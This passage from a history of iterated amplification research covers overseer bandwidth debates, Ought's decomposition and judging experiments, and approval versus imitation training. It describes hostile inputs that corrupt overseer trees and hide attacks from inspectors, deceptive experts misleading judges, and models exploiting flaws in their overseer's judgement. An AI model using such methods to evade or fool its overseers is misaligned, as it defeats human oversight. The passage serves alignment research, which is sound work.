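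But the agent works by trial and error, and Christiano had called searching for trees that perform well "scary business" because it brings back the usual dangers of machine learning. He now said that some trial and error was unavoidable and needed care. For example, if someone hides a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box and shows only its inputs and outputs, at some point the only option is to guess and check.

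Wei Dai's last example was predicting a property of a molecule. A model might learn to predict it directly, whereas an overseer who divides the task might call for a simulation of quantum mechanics, which is much harder to learn. Christiano replied that the system only had to find whatever pattern the reinforcement learning agent would find. If people could not understand the pattern's structure, someone would need a separate argument that it was safe. Wei Dai asked why the overseer should not just train an ordinary model on the measurements and consult it in the next round. Christiano agreed that this might happen, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two. The overseers would still have to reproduce or verify most of the model's work. The discussion had moved from correcting errors to overseeing a model that nobody fully understands, and neither of them had a method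 for doing so.

### Faces, creative ideas and a hybrid overseer

The argument about tacit knowledge continued under Saunders's post, which quoted Christiano on how a low-bandwidth overseer could classify images. Christiano had played three rounds of a game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture contains. One might say that it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then support that by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees. If they still disagree once they get down to a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel. Christiano thought that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same chain of claims in reverse.

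A commenter objected that this works only if people can explain the differences between the categories. For example, people can reliably tell apart photographs of two individuals who look alike without being able to say how. In such a case, an honest debater would have no simpler claim to make.

The thread under *Prize for probable problems* contained a similar objection about creative insight, which was that people who solve a hard problem often cannot say where the idea came from. Saunders described a way to use knowledge that nobody can state. Suppose the task is to find a string of zeros and ones that passes a test. The group searches all the short strings, and distillation trains a model on the results. In the next round, the overseer asks the model how likely a string starting with 0 is to lead to a solution, asks the same about 1, and explores the more promising branch. The overseer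 can therefore use what the model has learned without anyone having to explain it. This does not solve the problem of the two faces, because there the tacit knowledge belongs to a human who is not allowed to look at the whole photograph.

Another comment under Saunders's post proposed combining his two versions. A high-bandwidth system could construct the core for reasoning that a low-bandwidth system needs, or oversee that system. This might help if unaided humans are not clever enough to do either. The high-bandwidth system would process fewer inputs and run for less time than if it had to do everything. One reply gave a hypothetical example in which a tree of 10²⁰ steps would probably have a security failure, while a tree of 10¹⁵ steps would not and would be large enough for the job.

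If each step had an independent one-in-10¹⁷ chance of corruption, the smaller tree would fail about 1% of the time, and the larger would contain about 1,000 corrupted steps. But an attacker who chooses the input can do much better than chance. People could inspect the new overseer before using it, but a commenter pointed out that a corrupted system could hide the original attack in its output and so corrupt the inspectors. The hybrid shortens the period when an attack can succeed, but one success could compromise everything built afterwards.

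### The prize

Christiano had hoped the prize would bring him an argument that every natural fix for some problem would fail. Entries closed on 20 April, three days after Saunders's post. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano gave Wei Dai $5,000 for his post and the surrounding discussion. Wei Dai had not entered it, and Christiano had to ask for permission to consider it.

Eric Langlois won the $3,000 award for arguing that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that it could carry out any computation. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. Meta-execution could represent one using a pointer to the tape's contents and another to the machine's position on the tape.

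Langlois compared the danger to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker takes over a program by stringing together pieces of its existing code. A hostile input might likewise string together steps that are harmless on their own. Saunders feared that members who see little would also fail to notice this. If so, the restriction could protect each member but make the whole group less secure.

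Saunders received $2,000 for his own post. Christiano classed it as a clarification that explained a design constraint likely to make people less optimistic about his plan. All three awards concern the restriction on what overseers may read. Wei Dai had argued that the restriction loses too much knowledge, and Langlois had argued that it may not provide the security meant to justify that loss.

### What the June chat left open

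In June, Christiano, Wei Dai, Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought held an online discussion, which Saunders summarised in *Amplification Discussion Notes* (2018). Stuhlmüller asked how the group would handle a command full of unknown words, such as "Gyre a farbled bleg." Christiano suggested that its members look up or propose definitions and test them against examples of how people use the words.

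The harder case is a concept that no overseer can understand. Christiano suggested searching through many candidate concepts and checking what each one does. For instance, the group should check whether a notion of an "elegant" proof picks out promising lines of inquiry, and what else it would infer from calling a proof elegant. Stuhlmüller asked how anyone could make those checks without already having the concepts of proof and inquiry. He noted that examples were little help, because people can only give ones that use concepts they know. The notes do not explain how a group that reasons with such concepts would stay corrigible.

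The exchanges also leave open how much harm honest mistakes could do. Christiano wanted the process that evaluates a design to have any information about its dangers that the process generating it has. Saunders worried about a generator that starts to favour designs with harmful side effects before it has learned why they score well. Christiano was prepared to accept such cases as honest mistakes, and had seen none that threatened human survival. He thought them much less worrying than failures of alignment, though he believed Wei Dai disagreed or was very unsure.

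The commenter zhukeepa had made a similar point under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, comparing the AI to a new chief executive who lacks the founder's feel for the company. Christiano had replied that he expected subtle but catastrophic errors by a well-meaning system to be quite rare. A comment under the June notes gave two reasons to doubt this. Small errors might compound faster than users could correct them, and a well-meaning AI might build an unaligned successor before it was capable enough to recognise the danger.

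## Late 2018 to 2026: what happened to these questions as amplification research declined

By autumn 2018, two of the disputed questions looked testable: whether people or models could do hard tasks in small pieces, and whether limiting what each copy sees would keep the whole group safe. Most of the experiments that followed addressed the first question.

### Five puzzles and no human

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a model on five algorithmic puzzles without showing it the correct solutions. In one puzzle, a table assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. The model must add up the values of all the strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`, where each star stands for either digit. The overseer replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, asks the model for the total in each case, and adds the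 two totals.

At the start of training the model answers at random, but the overseer can look up single strings, so the overseer can work out the total for any pattern with one star. Once the model has learned those totals, the overseer can use the model's answers to work out totals for patterns with two stars, and so on. The example pattern covers 16 strings, but the overseer never needs more than two answers at a time.

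The overseer in these experiments was a hand-written program. A second model learned to imitate the program from 6,000 to 24,000 queries, depending on the puzzle, and then replaced it in generating the training data. A model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The amplified model did about as well as the directly trained one, but needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

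Training can therefore build up from small pieces if someone already knows how to divide the task. Wei Dai's doubts were about tasks for which nobody could write the division down, and Christiano and colleagues said that their experiments "don't shed any light" on whether humans can divide up interesting real tasks. OpenAI explained in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) that it had not yet used a person because that would introduce complications, though it planned to.

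Christiano and colleagues still thought real tasks would divide well enough. To compare two designs for a transit system, copies of the model could estimate costs, look for risks and check how each group of passengers would fare. A person would then weigh the results. The division didn't have to be efficient, because a group of copies that did only 10% better than a single copy would still give the model something to learn from.

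Christiano and colleagues never showed the overseer a whole puzzle because they wanted the method to work on material too long for a person to read, such as a hundred-page design document, not because they were defending against attack. The trained model read everything, and they expected that it might discard the overseer's steps and learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Such shortcuts make the model efficient, but they also mean that dividing a problem carefully during training does not guarantee that the model will follow careful steps afterwards.

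### Reading tests and ten-minute turns

In the last two months of 2018, Ought (2018) tested the human side of amplification in seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant usually had 90 seconds to work on part of a question and could pass subquestions to others.

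Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few. Ought found that the time limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters of input or output for each piece.

In a separate series, participants took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming puzzles and left notes for whoever came next. Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Some puzzles divided naturally into parts. *Solving math problems by relay* gives the example of a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. But some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, and strangers sometimes passed on bugs, so Ought could not tell how many failures came from dividing the work.

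Ought called these sessions exploratory and thought the method "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The slowness does less damage to Christiano's plan because a model in his training loop learns to answer the lower questions directly, whereas people with no trained assistants have to work through the entire tree. But the slowness did make the plan very hard to test with people.

### From doing the task to judging it

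In March 2019 Ought switched from having people complete tasks in pieces to having them judge finished answers in pieces. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant might now decide which of two lists was better.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) attributes the change partly to the trees becoming extremely large for any interesting task. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is little point in reconstructing them from fragments. Another of Ought's reasons was that, in training, a model that cannot copy a demonstration exactly needs some measure of which imperfect attempts are better, and judgements provide one.

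The new experiments added an expert who tried to deceive the judge. The judge had to say what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters of the review, never all of it. The deceptive expert and an honest one, who had both read the review, offered different answers. The judge could ask up to six questions, and whenever the experts disagreed on one, another judge had to choose between their replies in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except quotations and where they appeared in the review.

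Ought reported in October 2019 that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably. Trees grew too large here as well. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their ideas suited only music reviews or the rules of the game. Saunders and Christiano suggested that the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use for deciding between the two answers, and then follow it. Ought thought none of the strategies was sufficient on its own.

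Saunders had joined Ought as a research intern in May and led its machine learning projects. One system used the language model GPT-2 to split questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" into web searches, and correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a standard set. Ought considered this weak evidence that models could learn to divide questions.

### One step of an argument

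Saunders was also first author of Ought's last experiment of this kind. In Ought (2020), experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were clearly true or clearly false. Each expert supported their claims with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined them. Each judge then saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

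The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 individual judgements. Judges who saw only a claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, and the most favourable settings for combining judgements, the procedure accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true. It rejected the other 14 true claims, and classified about 69% of all the claims correctly.

Ought had chosen those settings after seeing the data. With a more ordinary choice, requiring the 25th percentile of the judgements to exceed 50%, accuracy fell to 59%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. Ought also could not show that arguments with subclaims did better than arguments with quotations alone, although amplification depends on deeper trees being able to do more.

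Judges accepted one false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation could correct the impression. In eight of the nine false claims that passed at the ordinary setting, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. Having more judges read the same fragment does little to prevent this, for the same reason that a vote among Christiano's copies would not stop a misleading argument.

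Some true claims failed because the evidence for them was spread over too many sentences. One review expressed approval through a long description of the indignities a character suffers, but no single sentence amounted to praise. Wei Dai's translator has the same problem, losing much of their skill when shown one word at a time.

These judges saw about 400 to 600 characters per step, or roughly 70 to 110 words. Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer would see about two words at the input size Christiano thought safe. The judges' difficulty at 70 words is a bad sign for an overseer with a much tighter limit, at least on tasks that depend on tone and context. This evidence is far from decisive, because the trees had only two levels and the judges' instructions changed during the experiments. Ought expected larger trees and better rebuttals to help, but it had ended this line of experiments by the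 end of 2019.

Ought turned to Elicit, a tool that helps people make forecasts where there is little data. Its *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argues for automation partly because "human work is too expensive" to supply good reasoning on the scale Ought wanted. Ought still thought that surpassing human reasoning would probably require either debate or dividing up tasks or their evaluation, but it called all of these unproven. It moved on without having found that the idea fails.

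Language models soon made it easier to test. The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, arithmetic problems with expressions nested inside one another. Working in steps, the model solved 66% of problems at the first level of nesting, 39% at the second and 17% at the third. When it had to answer directly, it solved 15%, 4% and under 2%. Dividing the work helped a lot, but a single wrong step spoils the final answer, and deeper nesting adds more steps that can go wrong.

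### Imitation or approval

Ought's move to judging answers also changed the security problem. In the 2018 experiments, the model learned to imitate what the amplified group would say. If the group instead scores the model's answers, the model learns to produce whatever gets a high score. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats imitative amplification and approval-based amplification as separate proposals.

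Wei Dai worked out the reasons for the change from an email exchange in September 2019 with Christiano, Saunders and Hubinger. Christiano saw a serious problem with imitation once the amplified overseer becomes too sophisticated for the model to copy, because the closest available copy may be a poor one. Similarly, a beginner who reproduces 95% of a grandmaster's moves can still lose because of the other 5%. Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its behaviour, as a teacher does for a child, and back off whenever the model stopped learning, but he got no reply on that point.

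Saunders's reason was more practical. Approval made experiments with people easier, because the experiments needed smaller trees and could use experts who had read everything. He leaned towards imitation where it was feasible. He also thought the approval version could give the model the right goal, but said he still needed to give Wei Dai a fuller argument.

Wei Dai worried that a model trained on approval would find the flaws in its overseer's judgement. Hubinger mostly agreed, and was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation. The film reviews show what a flaw of this kind might look like. An expert who wanted to mislead the judges could look for quotations like the one about "kids", and a model rewarded for convincing them would have the same incentive.

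### The low-bandwidth overseer drops out

In another exchange in 2019, Wei Dai asked Hubinger whether his plans assumed a high-bandwidth overseer. Hubinger replied that a low-bandwidth one "seems unlikely to be competitive to me", though it would be nice if it worked. He preferred to handle strange, hostile inputs with a filtered form of HCH, and expected the human to drop out of the process fairly early, once the model had learned to divide questions itself.

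Wei Dai asked whether anyone had written up the case against low bandwidth and whether Christiano accepted it. As far as Dai remembered, Christiano was still evenly split between the two overseers, which is less favourable to low bandwidth than the view Saunders had attributed to him. Hubinger gave a brief judgement and did not estimate how much the restriction would reduce capability.

Hubinger trusted inspecting the model's internals more. During training, an amplified version of an earlier model would inspect the current one and check that its reasoning was visible. This requires training to be gradual enough for the earlier version to understand its successor. Wei Dai pointed out that people sometimes see where a line of thought is going and jump to the end, so a future training method might do the same. He also wanted evidence that the inspection would catch every class of attack. Hubinger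 said that how to look for attacks was still a very open question.

Christiano had doubts about testing meta-execution before he concluded that it could not work by itself. In his 2016 essay on security amplification, he wrote that people could easily try meta-execution, but that even if it worked, it would be hard to tell whether it made anything more secure.

One of Ought's side projects is relevant to Eric Langlois's objection that a hostile input might run like a program. Derek Elkins built Affable, which answers questions by recording a person's actions and repeating them automatically. Ought wrote in its December 2018 update that Elkins had used it on the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation. After a person had worked through two short expressions, the recorded actions were enough to evaluate every other expression, including ones that loop forever.

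This resembles Saunders's lookup table on a very small scale. A few recorded responses, used repeatedly, can carry out any computation, which supports Christiano's hope that simple pieces could add up to something powerful. But whoever writes the expression chooses the computation, and checking each recorded response would not reveal what that computation does. Elkins was testing automation and did not try to attack the system.

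Years after the AI Alignment Forum republished that essay, a reader asked why people rarely discussed security amplification and meta-execution any more. The reader had found one passing reference in three years. Another reader replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy might not behave well. Christiano had already acknowledged this gap in his argument.

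### Christiano in 2021, Wei Dai in 2025

By 2021 Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center and was working from individual hard cases. He told Filan that he would pick something an AI could learn where it was unclear how an aligned AI could learn anything equally useful. He would then try to design an algorithm that made this possible. Wei Dai's 2018 example of predicting a molecule's properties was a case of this kind.

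Christiano also distrusted research problems that begin by assuming some part of the algorithm works well, because too much of the difficulty tends to end up in that part. He preferred assumptions about the world the system would operate in, such as that no single decision could do great harm. If that assumption is false, good average performance is not enough, because a system might behave well for a quadrillion decisions and then set out to kill everyone.

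The two problems resemble the ones that separated Saunders's two kinds of overseer. A system has to use knowledge that its overseer lacks, which favours letting the overseer see more, and it has to avoid rare disasters, which was the reason for letting the overseer see less. Christiano did not expect the eventual solution to divide neatly into these two parts, but he found it useful to work on one problem at a time.

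Wei Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (November 2025) lists problems he had spent years trying to make clear, including ones about iterated amplification, corrigibility, metaphilosophy and the manipulation of humans by AI. When a commenter asked whether anyone had made progress on them, he replied that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems with amplification and proposed solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work". His main concern by then was that company leaders, officials and voters might allow advanced AI to go ahead without knowing about such problems.

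A commenter objected that the longer a problem goes without anyone describing a clear catastrophe it would cause, the less likely it is to matter. This objection obviously applies to metaphilosophy, which Saunders had thought a developer using a low-bandwidth overseer would need to solve before training began. In the comments on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Wei Dai wrote that his first choice was to pause AI development, and that his second plan included work on making AI better at philosophy. He worried that there might not be time for the second plan, and that it would be much easier to make an AI look good at philosophy than to make it actually good.
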